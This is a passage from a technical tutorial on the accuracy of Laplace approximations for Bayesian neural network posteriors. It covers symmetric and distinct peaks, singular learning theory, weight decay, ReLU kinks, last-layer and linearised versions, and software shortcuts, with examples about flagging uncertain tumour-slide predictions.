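In a network with one hidden layer of 10 tanh units, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the output, because the network adds up the same terms in a different order. Flipping the sign of every weight into and out of one unit also leaves the output unchanged, as in the tutorial's two-weight network. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) credits these observations to a 1993 paper by Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen. There are 10! ways to order the units and 2¹⁰ ways to choose their signs, so each function has 10! × 2¹⁰ = 3,715,891,200 equivalent weight settings. Even a network with two hidden units and seven weights has eight equivalent settings for each function.

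All these settings have the same posterior density, because the likelihood depends only on the network's outputs and the usual Gaussian prior depends only on the sizes of the weights. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives the general rule that two weight settings with the same outputs and prior density have the same posterior density. If one of the 3.7 billion settings is a peak, they all are. The posterior therefore can't have the unique maximum that Kasprzak and colleagues assume, and their likelihood gap κ is zero.

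A better proof would not help, because the total variation distance itself is large. Suppose the posterior has K equal peaks, far apart, and a Gaussian matches one of them perfectly. The region around that peak has probability 1 under the Gaussian and 1/K under the posterior, so the distance is about 1 − 1/K. This is 0.5 for two peaks and within a billionth of the maximum, 1, for 3.7 billion peaks.

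But the copies all make the same predictions. The predictive distribution is an average over the K peaks, and since each peak gives the same predictions, any one of them is enough to compute it. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) gives the extreme case of a posterior spread evenly over every reordering of a single weight setting, where the weights have a large variance but the output has none. This failure alone therefore doesn't harm a flag, even though the total variation distance is close to its maximum.

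Equivalent peaks can cause problems for variational inference, which fits a Gaussian by optimisation without tying its centre to a peak. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that the fitted Gaussian can lie between two equivalent peaks, where the network predicts worse. The Laplace approximation avoids this because it centres its Gaussian on the weights that training found.

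### Peaks that make different predictions

Suppose a posterior has two equally weighted peaks, and the networks at one peak agree with those at the other on the training data but not elsewhere. For an unseen tissue slide, networks at the first peak give a tumour probability of 0.99, and networks at the second give 0.02. The exact predictive probability is (0.99 + 0.02)/2 = 0.505, so a flag based on the exact posterior would send the slide to a pathologist. A narrow Gaussian around the first peak gives about 0.99, so a flag based on that Gaussian would not send the slide to a pathologist.

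A different uncertainty score would not flag the slide either. The variance of the tumour probability is about 0.24 under the exact posterior but close to zero under the Gaussian, because none of the networks sampled from the Gaussian come from the second peak. The total variation distance is about 0.5 here, much less than in the harmless case of the 3.7 billion copies, so using it to measure danger to the flag would wrongly rank the harmless case as worse.

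The harm from a second peak depends on how much of the probability it holds. If it held 1% instead of half, the exact posterior would give 0.98, and the slide would go unflagged with that method too.

Real networks do seem to settle on different functions. For *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-100, a data set of photographs in 100 classes. They compared pairs of networks by how far their predictions diverged from the pair's average. The divergence on ordinary test images was nearly the same for every pair, and they concluded that training two similar networks was extremely unlikely. On photographs of house numbers, which none of the networks had trained on, the divergence varied more from pair to pair and did not correlate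 significantly with the divergence on ordinary images. Two networks that mostly agree on familiar data may therefore disagree a lot or hardly at all about an unfamiliar input.

Laurent and colleagues also compared a Laplace approximation around one trained network with a combination of ten, each around a separately trained network. On CIFAR-100, the combination lowered the false-positive rate at 95% recall for out-of-distribution images from 40.6% to 20.1%. The rate fell from 74.6% to 32.1% for a 392-weight network trained on handwritten digits, but only from 82.3% to 77.2% for a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The extra peaks clearly carry information that a flag can use, although calibration on CIFAR-100 got worse. The share of the posterior that each peak holds can't be estimated from these results, because training runs are not a random sample from the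 posterior.

The posterior's peaks may not be isolated. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (Ryum and Kang, 2026) reviews a line of work that began in 2018, when Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks. The loss usually rises along a straight line between two networks. Entezari and colleagues found in 2022 that reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's removes much of this rise if the networks are wide enough. In 2026, Ito and colleagues found that width can do this even without reordering, provided the outputs' confidence is recalibrated.

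A low-loss path that leads out of the ball around θ̂ passes through weights that fit the data almost as well as θ̂, so κ is close to zero and the bounds are weaker. Predictions on other inputs can also change along the path, because a low training loss constrains predictions only on the training data.

A Gaussian that suits one end of such a path may not suit the middle. Ryum and Kang trained image classifiers at four widths, with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and moved step by step from one trained posterior to another. In the widest networks, the mean weights at the midpoint still gave a fairly accurate network, but averaging over weights sampled around them lost most of that accuracy. The hidden layers' output was much weaker at the midpoint, so the ratio of squared noise to squared signal was about four times as high. Halving the standard deviations there recovered most of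 the lost accuracy. These Gaussians came from variational inference, but a Laplace approximation would have the same difficulty because it uses a single covariance for the whole region.

The number of peaks that matter for predictions may still be manageable. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, took up to 10 million posterior samples from small networks, using thousands of separate sampling runs. The posterior looked less fragmented as networks grew. The log-probability that the combined samples gave to the correct answers levelled off after 10 to 20 runs, far below 3.7 billion. This is encouraging, but the measure averages over ordinary data, and the house-number results suggest it may be a poor guide to disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

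### Directions without curvature

The Laplace approximation also needs the loss to curve upwards in every direction from θ̂. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix is the expected curvature per example when the model is correct. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models.

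A network with two weights and output f(x) = w₁w₂x is enough to show the problem. If the correct output is always zero, the expected squared error is proportional to (w₁w₂)². Its Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | 2w₂² | 4w₁w₂ |
| **w₂** | 4w₁w₂ | 2w₁² |

At the origin, every entry of the Hessian is zero, so it has no inverse. There is therefore no covariance matrix, and the Laplace estimate of Z divides by zero. The loss is also zero everywhere else on the two axes, and the Hessian has no inverse at those points either, because at a point (a, 0) the curvature is 2a² across the axis but zero along it. The tutorial's network, w₁ tanh(w₂x), behaves almost the same way near the origin.

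Watanabe's theory uses volume instead of curvature. It measures the share of possible weight settings with a loss below some small number t, and how fast that share shrinks as t goes to zero. For example, take two weights that each lie between −1 and 1. With the bowl-shaped loss w₁² + w₂², about 0.008% of settings have a loss below 0.0001. With the loss (w₁w₂)², about 5.6% do, which is some 700 times as many.

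Apart from logarithmic factors, the share shrinks in proportion to t^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, so λ = 1 for the bowl. If the loss is a product of even powers, w₁^(2k₁) w₂^(2k₂), and the prior is smooth and positive at the origin, λ is the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂). This is a special case of a formula in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023). In the example, k₁ = k₂ = 1, so λ = ½.

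The learning coefficient λ replaces d/2 in several classical results. The Bayesian information criterion, a model selection score derived from Laplace's formula, adds a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d weights. Watanabe's corrected penalty is λ log n, which can be far smaller. The expected prediction error of the exact Bayesian average, measured by the KL divergence from the true distribution, is about λ/n. For the MAP estimate it is C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in a singular model and equal to it in a regular one. This strengthens the case for averaging over weights in singular models, but the usual Gaussian is the wrong distribution to average over.

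ReLU networks are singular almost everywhere. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, use this to prove that the Fisher information matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every weight setting where at least one hidden unit has a nonzero incoming weight or bias.

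Rescaling accounts for only part of the singularity. For a ReLU network with 21 weights, Murfet and colleagues estimated learning coefficients between 0.53 and 0.56, depending on the function that generated the data. A regular model with 21 weights would have a coefficient of 10.5. For one of those functions, the weights that reproduce it exactly form a five-dimensional surface. If the loss were quadratic in the other 16 directions, the coefficient would be 8, so the loss is far from quadratic even in those directions.

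### The 2020 experiment

Murfet and colleagues also ran one of the first direct tests of the Laplace approximation in singular networks. They generated data from small random networks with three inputs and three outputs, and trained networks of the same design on that data. Each network had one or five hidden layers of ReLU units, followed by two more layers, A and B, with or without a ReLU between them. A and B had nine weights each. They froze the earlier layers at their trained values and treated either B alone or both A and B as uncertain. They made predictions from 1,000 weight settings, drawn either from the Laplace approximation or by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from the posterior without assuming it has a particular shape.

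Average prediction error was measured as a function of 1/n, using 30 data sets and 10,000 test points. The table gives the slope, which is an empirical learning coefficient. Lower values are better.

| Method | 1 layer, no ReLU | 5 layers, no ReLU | 1 layer, ReLU | 5 layers, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC over A and B | 9.7 | 1.29 | 3.1 | 0.84 |
| MCMC over B only | 6.4 | 1.30 | 3.2 | 1.47 |
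| MAP estimate | 10.7 | 1.44 | 5.3 | 1.98 |
| Laplace over B only | 2,155 | 2,039 | 1,121 | 1,416 |
| Laplace over A and B | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The infinite scores are consistent with the theory. Without a ReLU between them, A and B affect the output only through their product, like w₁ and w₂ above. Murfet and colleagues attribute the numerical breakdown to a degenerate Hessian.

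The scores for B alone are much stranger. The paper predicted that this version would do worse than the MAP estimate, but also expected it "to be sound", and it came out 200 to 1,400 times worse. With everything else frozen, the output is linear in B, and the noise and the prior are both Gaussian. The posterior over B is therefore exactly Gaussian, so a correct Laplace approximation has no error and should have matched the MCMC scores for the same layer. A miscalculated covariance or a centre away from the peak could explain the gap, but the shape of the posterior cannot, so these scores are not evidence that last-layer Laplace fails because networks are singular.

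Later work has confirmed the theoretical point more convincingly than the experiment did. Wei and Lau plotted the posterior of a two-weight tanh network and found it far from Gaussian even with 5,000 examples, including when the true weights were away from the origin. The theory replaces the Gaussian with a mixture of simple product forms, which the posterior approaches after a change of coordinates. Wei and Lau used this result to design a variational approximation that fitted and predicted better than a Gaussian-based version. They also warn that, in singular models, a smaller KL divergence from the posterior doesn't guarantee better predictions.

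Rügamer studied networks with more hidden units than the true function needs. The posterior over their weights never shrinks to a point, even with unlimited data, so the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply. Uncertainty about the output still goes to zero if the posterior concentrates on one function.

### What weight decay restores

In practice, software rarely fails to invert the Hessian, partly because weight decay adds curvature α. Most software also replaces the data part of the Hessian with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, JᵀΛJ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs on the training data with respect to the weights, and Λ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. This matrix has no negative curvature, so adding α always gives a matrix whose inverse is a valid covariance.

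The bounds, however, concern the exact Hessian, which can still be singular after weight decay. For example, a ReLU unit with input weights w and output weight v can be replaced by two units, one with weights √c w and √c v and the other with √(1−c) w and √(1−c) v. For any c between 0 and 1, the two units produce c and 1 − c times the original output, so their sum matches it. The sum of the squared weights is also unchanged, so the posterior density is constant along a curve of weight settings. If the weights on this curve maximize the density, the peak is not unique, and the exact curvature along the curve is zero.

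The Gauss–Newton matrix misses this because it leaves out a term that depends on the remaining training error. In this case, that term exactly cancels the α from weight decay. Such redundancy seems to be common. Kobialka and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and found more redundant groups of units in larger networks, at nearly every posterior sample.

Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale a unit, because the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights are balanced. But ordinary training may stop before reaching that balance. Laurent and colleagues calculated the rescaling that would minimise the penalty for 392-weight networks trained with weight decay. None of the networks was already scaled this way, so each had an equivalent version with a lower total loss. The trained weights were therefore not even at a local peak of the posterior.

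Even where weight decay does restore positive curvature, there is too little of it for the bounds. Kasprzak and colleagues use curvature per example, which in a flat direction is m = α/n. That single direction adds n/α to T, and their condition √(T/n) < r then requires a ball with a radius larger than 1/√α = σ, the standard deviation of the prior. Their condition m > rM in turn requires

M < α^(3/2) / n

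With α = 1 and 50,000 examples, the third derivatives of the average log posterior would have to stay below 0.00002 throughout a ball wider than the prior's standard deviation, so the function would have to be almost exactly quadratic there. With six million flat directions instead of one, the limit falls to about 0.000000008. More data lowers the limit, while stronger weight decay raises it but moves the network away from the best fit.

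The same thing happens in a newer bound. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, bound the Hellinger distance, which is never smaller than the total variation distance. Their theorem allows several peaks, with a Gaussian for each, and covers the ordinary Laplace approximation when there is only one. The leading term is

13 d^(3/2) M / (√n ρ³)

where ρ² is the smallest curvature per example and 6M is a limit on the third derivatives. Take d = 10, n = 10,000 and M = 0.01. If ρ² = 1, the term is 0.04, which is useful. If ρ² = 0.01, it is 41, and any value above 1 gives no information about the total variation distance. If only weight decay with α = 1 supplies the curvature, ρ² is 0.0001 and the term is about 41,000.

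Katsevich and Spokoiny lower the effective dimension but penalize changes in the Hessian along flat directions more heavily. This tradeoff would be worthwhile if the valley of good weights were straight. In a network, the valleys usually bend, as the curve w₁w₂ = 1 does, and the Hessian's eigenvectors rotate along them.

### Kinks in the loss

All these bounds need the Hessian to change smoothly near θ̂, and most need a third derivative. ReLU networks don't meet these conditions. For example, a single unit with output ReLU(x − b), trained on one example with input x and target 1, has the loss ½(1 − ReLU(x − b))². As b rises past x, the unit switches off and the slope of the loss jumps from 1 to 0. The loss has no second derivative at b = x, and the Hessian on either side doesn't reflect the jump.

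Each pair of a hidden unit and a training example can produce such a kink. A layer of 1,000 units trained on 50,000 images can produce up to 50 million surfaces in weight space where kinks occur, so a ball of any useful size around θ̂ is likely to cross many of them.

Averaging over many examples smooths out the kinks. Murfet and colleagues analyze a single ReLU unit with evenly spread inputs and unlimited examples, and find that the second derivative of the expected loss is continuous and only the third jumps. A large data set may therefore come close to meeting the smoothness condition, but none of the bounds covers a real ReLU network's loss, which is a finite sum of kinked terms.

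The simple fix is to use a smooth activation function such as tanh or SiLU, which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. In the 21-weight network, a very sharp SiLU gave almost the same learning coefficients as a ReLU, for example 0.522 instead of 0.526, which suggests that the kinks are not what makes networks singular. But the third derivatives grow with the square of the corner's sharpness, so a sharp SiLU satisfies the condition only with an M so large that the bound is useless. A gently curved activation is better for anyone who wants a guarantee.

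### More weights than data

In general, the bounds need n to be much larger than d². For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, d is about 11 million weights, so d² is about 120 trillion, but n is only 50,000 training images.

This comparison is too harsh, because it counts weights that the data barely affect. On 50,000 images with 100 classes, the network produces five million output scores. At least six million directions in weight space therefore leave all the scores unchanged, to first order. With weight decay, these directions add almost nothing to the effective dimension. The learning coefficients also suggest that the effective dimension is well below the number of weights. Watanabe's count of effective parameters is twice λ, which is about 1.1 for the network with 21 weights.

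The effective dimension would still have to be well below 224 for n = 50,000 to be much larger than its square, so the images could determine at most a few dozen of the 11 million directions. Even then, the Hessian must not change much across the region, and bent valleys violate that condition. Counting effective weights therefore removes most of the apparent shortage of data but does not produce a usable guarantee.

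### Which failures affect the flag

| Failure | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| Reordered or sign-flipped copies of a peak | None |
| Peaks with different functions | A flag can miss inputs on which they disagree |
| Directions that change no output for any input | None under the exact posterior, but possible errors when the Gaussian follows a bent valley in a straight line |
| Directions that change outputs only for unfamiliar inputs | Can be large, and the Gaussian may get the amount wrong |
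| ReLU kinks | Unclear, and avoidable with a smooth activation |
| More weights than the bounds allow | None by itself if the extra weights are redundant |

When the Laplace approximation misses copies of a peak, this counts as error only because error is measured in weight space, but missing peaks where the network computes a different function is a real failure that no change of coordinates removes.

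Flat directions need more care because a flag depends on some of them. For example, a ReLU unit may be off for every training image but switch on for slides from an unfamiliar hospital. The training data don't constrain its output weight, so the posterior for that weight is just the prior, and the Laplace approximation gets this right. The resulting spread in the output should trigger the flag. Small changes to the unit's input weights also affect no training output, so the Gaussian is as wide as the prior there too. But this means the Gaussian allows larger changes that the exact posterior would rule out, because they could switch the unit on for training images and ruin the fit.

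Weight changes that leave every output the same can also make the Gaussian inaccurate when they follow a curve, because the Gaussian extends along a straight line. The network f(x) = w₁w₂x is again an example. With α = 1, noise and inputs that both have a variance of 1, and 1,000 examples for which the best product w₁w₂ is 1, the peak is very close to (1, 1). The valley of equally good fits is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, but the Gaussian extends along the straight line through (1, 1) in the direction (1, −1), with a standard deviation of about 0.71. One standard deviation along this line, at (1.5, 0.5), the product is only 0.75. The Gaussian's density there is 61% of its peak value, while the posterior's density is less than a trillionth of its peak value. Two standard deviations along, at (2, 0), the network outputs zero for every input.

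Networks drawn from such a Gaussian can predict badly even on familiar inputs, which makes them useless for telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This may have happened in the TinyImageNet test by Laurent and colleagues, where the Laplace approximation around one network classified 29.7% of images correctly, compared with 54% to 62% for the other single-network methods. The low score could also have other causes. Linearising the network avoids this error. At (1, 1), the derivative of w₁w₂x in the direction (1, −1) is zero, so the Gaussian's width in that direction adds nothing to the uncertainty of the linearised prediction.

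## Last-layer and linearised versions, where log-concavity holds

Last-layer Laplace treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and freezes the rest. Linearised Laplace treats every weight as uncertain but replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP estimate θ̂. In both versions the outputs depend linearly on the uncertain weights, which makes the posterior log-concave. The error guarantees therefore apply to the simplified model, but not to the network the engineer trained.

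### Freezing everything but the last layer

In a typical classifier, the earlier layers turn an input x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x). The last layer computes one raw score per class, z = Aφ(x) + b, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). For an example with label y, the cross-entropy loss is

log Σ exp(z_k) − z_y

Its second derivatives with respect to the scores form the matrix Λ = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The curvature in any direction v is therefore

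vᵀΛv = Σ p_k v_k² − (Σ p_k v_k)²

This is the variance of a quantity that takes the value v_k with probability p_k, so it can't be negative, and the loss is convex in the scores. The scores are linear in A and b, so the loss is also convex in those weights. A Gaussian prior adds curvature α in every direction, so the negative log posterior has curvature of at least α everywhere. The posterior is therefore strongly log-concave and has exactly one peak.

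With a Gaussian likelihood, as in regression, the loss is quadratic in A and b, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian and the Laplace approximation has no error. The huge last-layer errors in the 2020 experiment by Murfet and colleagues therefore could not come from the posterior's shape.

Freezing the earlier layers also avoids two other failures. Reordering the hidden units would require changing frozen weights, so the posterior no longer has equivalent copies of a peak. The ReLU kinks are all in the frozen part, so the loss is smooth in A and b.

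Some flat directions remain, because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 512 features and a bias, there are 513 such directions, and only the prior gives them any curvature. But these valleys are straight, and the Hessian is constant along them. They can therefore add almost nothing to the effective dimension in Katsevich and Spokoiny's bound without making another part of the bound larger, which was not possible with the bent valleys of a full network.

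### Linearising the whole network

The linearised network, f(x, θ̂) + J(x)(θ − θ̂), is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input, so it is a generalised linear model. The last-layer argument applies with J(x) in place of the features, so the posterior is strongly log-concave for a softmax likelihood and exactly Gaussian for a Gaussian likelihood.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) pointed out in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that much of the software already uses the linearised model implicitly. The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that involves the network's own second derivatives. These are zero in a model that is linear in its weights, so the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearised network. An engineer who uses this matrix has therefore approximated the model as well as the curvature.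 Daxberger and colleagues note that, for the last layer, the two matrices coincide and the linearised prediction is exact.

The network and its linearised version have the same outputs and first derivatives at θ̂, so their losses have the same slope there. If that slope is exactly zero, θ̂ is also the single peak of the linearised posterior. If training stopped early, the peak is elsewhere. Immer and colleagues tried moving to it by continuing the optimisation in the linearised model, where the problem is convex. This improved predictions on several small data sets, but it can't be used for large networks because it needs the derivatives for every training example in memory at once.

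### What the guarantees cover and leave out

The main gap in the general bound is that its user must separately limit the probability far from θ̂. Strong log-concavity fills this gap, because Katsevich and Spokoiny prove a separate result for strongly convex problems on how tightly the posterior concentrates around its peak. With a softmax loss and a Gaussian prior, every term in the bound therefore has an upper limit.

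The bound compares the Gaussian with the posterior of the simplified model, so it doesn't cover uncertainty that the simplified model leaves out. In last-layer Laplace, the variance of a score depends on the input only through φ(x), the features computed by the frozen layers. If those layers map an unfamiliar tissue slide to features typical of healthy tissue, the slide gets the same low uncertainty as healthy tissue, even if the last-layer posterior is exact. The frozen layers were also trained on the same labelled images used to fit the last layer, but the calculation treats the features as fixed in advance.

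The two versions can differ in whether they detect the change in the earlier example, where a ReLU unit is off for every training image but switches on for slides from an unfamiliar hospital. If the unit is in the final hidden layer, its outgoing weight is in the last layer, and the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior. Last-layer Laplace then reports extra uncertainty for those slides. If the unit is in an earlier layer, last-layer Laplace treats its outgoing weights as fixed and can miss the change. Linearised Laplace includes those weights, so it can detect the change in either case.

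Linearised Laplace instead leaves out the difference between the network and its first-order expansion. The expansion is exact at θ̂ but can be badly wrong at weights where the Gaussian places substantial probability. The accuracy bounds do not limit this error, because the original network does not appear in them.

### 5,130 weights and 50,000 images

A last layer with 512 features and 10 classes has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 weights. In general, the bounds require the number of training examples to be much larger than the square of the dimension. For this layer the square is about 26 million, while a data set such as CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Leaving out the 513 directions that shift all the scores equally only reduces the square to about 21 million. As with the full network, the bound is useless unless the effective dimension is well below 224, the approximate square root of 50,000.

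Published measurements of the effective dimension of a trained last layer are hard to find, but it is easy to limit from above. Spokoiny's version is Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), where the λᵢ are the curvatures that the data contribute. It can't exceed Σ λᵢ/α, and for a last layer the sum of the curvatures is

Σ λᵢ = Σ over training images of (‖φ‖² + 1)(1 − Σ p_k²)

Computing the limit on the effective dimension takes one pass over the training set. Suppose the weight decay coefficient is 0.0005, which corresponds to α = 25 with 50,000 images, and ‖φ‖² + 1 is 100 for every image. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on each training image, the sum is about 10,000 and the limit is 400, which is too high to be useful. If the probability is 0.9999, the limit is 40, and its square, 1,600, seems small enough compared with 50,000.

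Confident predictions lower the effective dimension, but they also make each image less informative. In a two-class problem, an image with predicted probability p contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p). At p = 0.9999, all 50,000 images together contribute as much as 20 images at p = 0.5. The third derivatives therefore grow relative to the curvature, and they are among the model-dependent factors that the rule of thumb omits. A small effective dimension is thus necessary but not sufficient for a useful bound here. An engineer would also have to compute how fast the Hessian, including the prior's contribution, changes.

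### Training data that the last layer separates perfectly

Networks often classify every training image correctly. The last layer then separates the classes perfectly, and scaling up A and b keeps raising the likelihood without limit on the scale. No finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists in that case, although Kasprzak and colleagues assume that one exists and is unique. A softmax layer with a full set of weights for every class breaks the uniqueness assumption even without perfect separation, because shifting all the scores equally leaves the likelihood unchanged.

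Bounds that need only the MAP estimate still apply, because the prior guarantees a single finite peak. The approximation can be good in such a case. Suppose a classifier has one weight w, with α = 25, and all 50,000 examples belong to the same class and have a feature value of 1. The likelihood keeps rising with w, but the posterior peaks at w = 5.83. Katsevich's formula for the main part of the error gives a total variation distance of about 0.009.

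The scale of the features matters, however. If the feature value is 10 instead of 1, the prior restrains the score much less, the training confidence rises from 99.7% to 99.995%, and the same formula gives about 0.07. These figures are for a single weight, and the error generally grows with the number of weights that the data constrain.

### What the software computes

The PyTorch library from Daxberger and colleagues defaults to last-layer Laplace with a Kronecker-factored Hessian and a prior that it tunes after training. Speed is one reason to prefer the last layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed predictions for the CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network took 1.2 seconds and last-layer Laplace took 1.7, while two versions that sampled the weights of all layers took 100 and 151 seconds.

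The full matrix is often too large to store, so practitioners simplify it. The table gives the storage for 512 features and 10 classes.

| Version | What it keeps | Stored entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The interaction of every pair of weights | 26.3 million |
| Kronecker-factored | One matrix for the features and one for the classes | About 263,000 |
| Diagonal | The curvature for each weight alone | 5,130 |

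The diagonal version can make a flag useless. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, so the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. If the data contribute a curvature of 99 to each weight and 99 to their interaction, and α = 1, then under the full matrix a familiar input with features (1, 1) has a score variance of 0.01, while an input with features (1, −1), unlike anything in training, has a variance of 2. The diagonal version omits the interaction and gives both inputs a variance of 0.02, so a flag based on that variance treats them the same.

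Kronecker factoring keeps the interactions between features but averages over the training images before multiplying. The exact matrix is the sum over images of a feature part times a confidence part. The factored version sums each part separately and then multiplies the totals, which gives the same result only if the two parts are unrelated.

The features an image activates are often related to its p(1 − p). Suppose a two-class problem with α = 1 has 9,900 easy images and 100 ambiguous ones. The easy images activate only one feature and have p(1 − p) = 0.001, while the ambiguous images activate only another and have p(1 − p) = 0.25. The exact standard deviations of the two weights are 0.30 for the easy feature and 0.20 for the ambiguous one. The factored version gives 0.17 and 0.86, which reverses their order.

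When the Laplace approximation covers all the layers, the Gauss–Newton matrix introduces its own error. In the network f(x) = w₁w₂x from the previous section, the exact curvature along the valley at the peak is 2, but the Gauss–Newton matrix plus the prior gives 1, so the Gaussian's standard deviation in that direction is 1 instead of 0.71. With the split ReLU unit, the error was in the opposite direction, because the exact curvature was zero and the software would have used α.

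Tuning the prior after training causes a different problem, because the weights were trained with the old prior. In the one-weight classifier with a feature value of 1, training with α = 25 puts the peak at 5.83. If the engineer then changes α to 1 without retraining, the software keeps the centre at 5.83 and computes a standard deviation of 0.08. The posterior for α = 1 peaks at 8.66, with a standard deviation of about 0.32. The two distributions barely overlap, so the total variation distance is close to 1, although the exact Laplace approximation would have been accurate for either prior.

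Methods for tuning α have different aims. Immer and colleagues chose the value that gave the best likelihood on validation data. The PyTorch library maximises Laplace's estimate of Z by default. Kristiadi and colleagues added a reward for uncertainty about images of random noise, because ordinary validation data don't cover inputs far from the training set. Antorán Cabiscol (2024) found in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* that tuning the prior of a linearised network conflicts with the standard use of stochastic optimisation, early stopping and normalisation layers, and developed corrections for all three.

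These choices can matter more than the differences between the theorems. Weber and colleagues fitted a small tanh network to noisy points on a sine curve and compared 32 combinations of curvature, tuning method and prediction method. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) ranged from 0.45 to 4.36. For last-layer Laplace with a full matrix and linearised predictions, it was 1.53 when they chose α by a grid search on the estimate of Z, and 0.45 when they tuned α and the noise level together for predictive likelihood. One toy regression can't show which method is best in general, but it does show that results can depend heavily on a setting the theorems take as given.

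No theorem about the exact Laplace approximation covers these changes, but part of the gap is easy to close. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the software's error is at most the exact approximation's error plus the distance between the two Gaussians, which standard formulas can bound. An engineer can skip the shortcuts for a last layer with 5,130 weights, because the full matrix takes only about 210 megabytes in double precision, but the matrix for a last layer with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes would have about 4.2 trillion entries.

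Interactions between weights can be kept even at that scale. Antorán Cabiscol used stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, to sample from the linearised posterior of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights, without assuming that any of the weights were independent. The training set was ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes.

### Why sampling underfits and linearising helps

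Drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the original network with each draw can make its predictions much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 80.9% for the trained network, 21.7% for the average over sampled networks, and 81.4% for the linearised network with the same Gaussian. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the three figures were 91.4%, 84.4% and 92.3%.

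A further approximation can improve the result, as the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x shows. The data and prior are the same as before, and the best slope w₁w₂ is 1. The Gaussian is centred very close to (1, 1) and, with the Gauss–Newton matrix, has a standard deviation of 1 along the direction (1, −1).

| Method | Average slope | Standard deviation of slope |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.00 | 0.03 |
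| Draws from the Gaussian, original network | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Draws from the Gaussian, linearised network | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The Gaussian is a poor match for the exact posterior over the weights, but it is the exact posterior of the linearised network, whose slope is w₁ + w₂ − 1. Moving the weights along (1, −1) changes the product w₁w₂ but not the sum w₁ + w₂.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, give the general form of this explanation. They split each draw from the Gaussian into a part that changes the linearised network's outputs on the training data and a part that doesn't. The data limit the first part, but only the prior limits the second, which therefore has variance 1/α in each direction. In the linearised network, the second part has no effect on the training outputs. In the original network, the weights that preserve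 those outputs lie on curved surfaces, so a long straight step leaves the surfaces and changes the outputs.

The steps are long because there are so many directions, at least six million for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With α = 25, the standard deviation along each is only 0.2, but together they put a typical draw about 490 units from θ̂.

Roy and colleagues tested the idea by increasing the amount of training data for a fixed number of weights, which leaves fewer flat directions, and the underfitting became milder. This supports the explanation, but more data also narrows the Gaussian in the other directions, which might also explain the improvement. Their remedy replaces the single long step with a random walk of many small steps and recomputes the curvature at each point, so that the path bends with the surface. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking only one step of this walk.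 The walk allows sampling with the original network, and it consistently improved the fit in their experiments, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

The Gaussian can also extend to bad weights without a curved valley. Immer and colleagues used a classifier with two weights, 5 tanh(wx + b), on data where the label switches from 0 to 1 as x increases. A long sampling run showed that the true posterior allows only positive values of w. The Gaussian is symmetric about its peak and extends to negative values, which reverse the predicted labels. The linearised network avoids this reversal by extending the behaviour near the peak.

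An older remedy is to shrink the Gaussian. In 2018, Ritter, Botev and Barber used a modified Kronecker factoring, called damping, that can reduce the covariance. Their method reached 80.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary sampling. Immer and colleagues warn that damping can significantly distort the posterior. Damping restores accuracy partly by making the sampled networks more alike, which also removes some of the disagreement that a flag relies on.

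Linearising keeps that disagreement for unfamiliar inputs, where it is useful. The flat directions can add their full prior variance there, but they add nothing to the variance on training images.

### Confidence far from the training data

A 2019 theorem by Hein and colleagues does concern the behaviour that a flag needs. They proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number δ brings a ReLU classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and far enough along a ray from the origin it stays on a single piece. The score then grows in proportion to δ, so the confidence approaches 100%.

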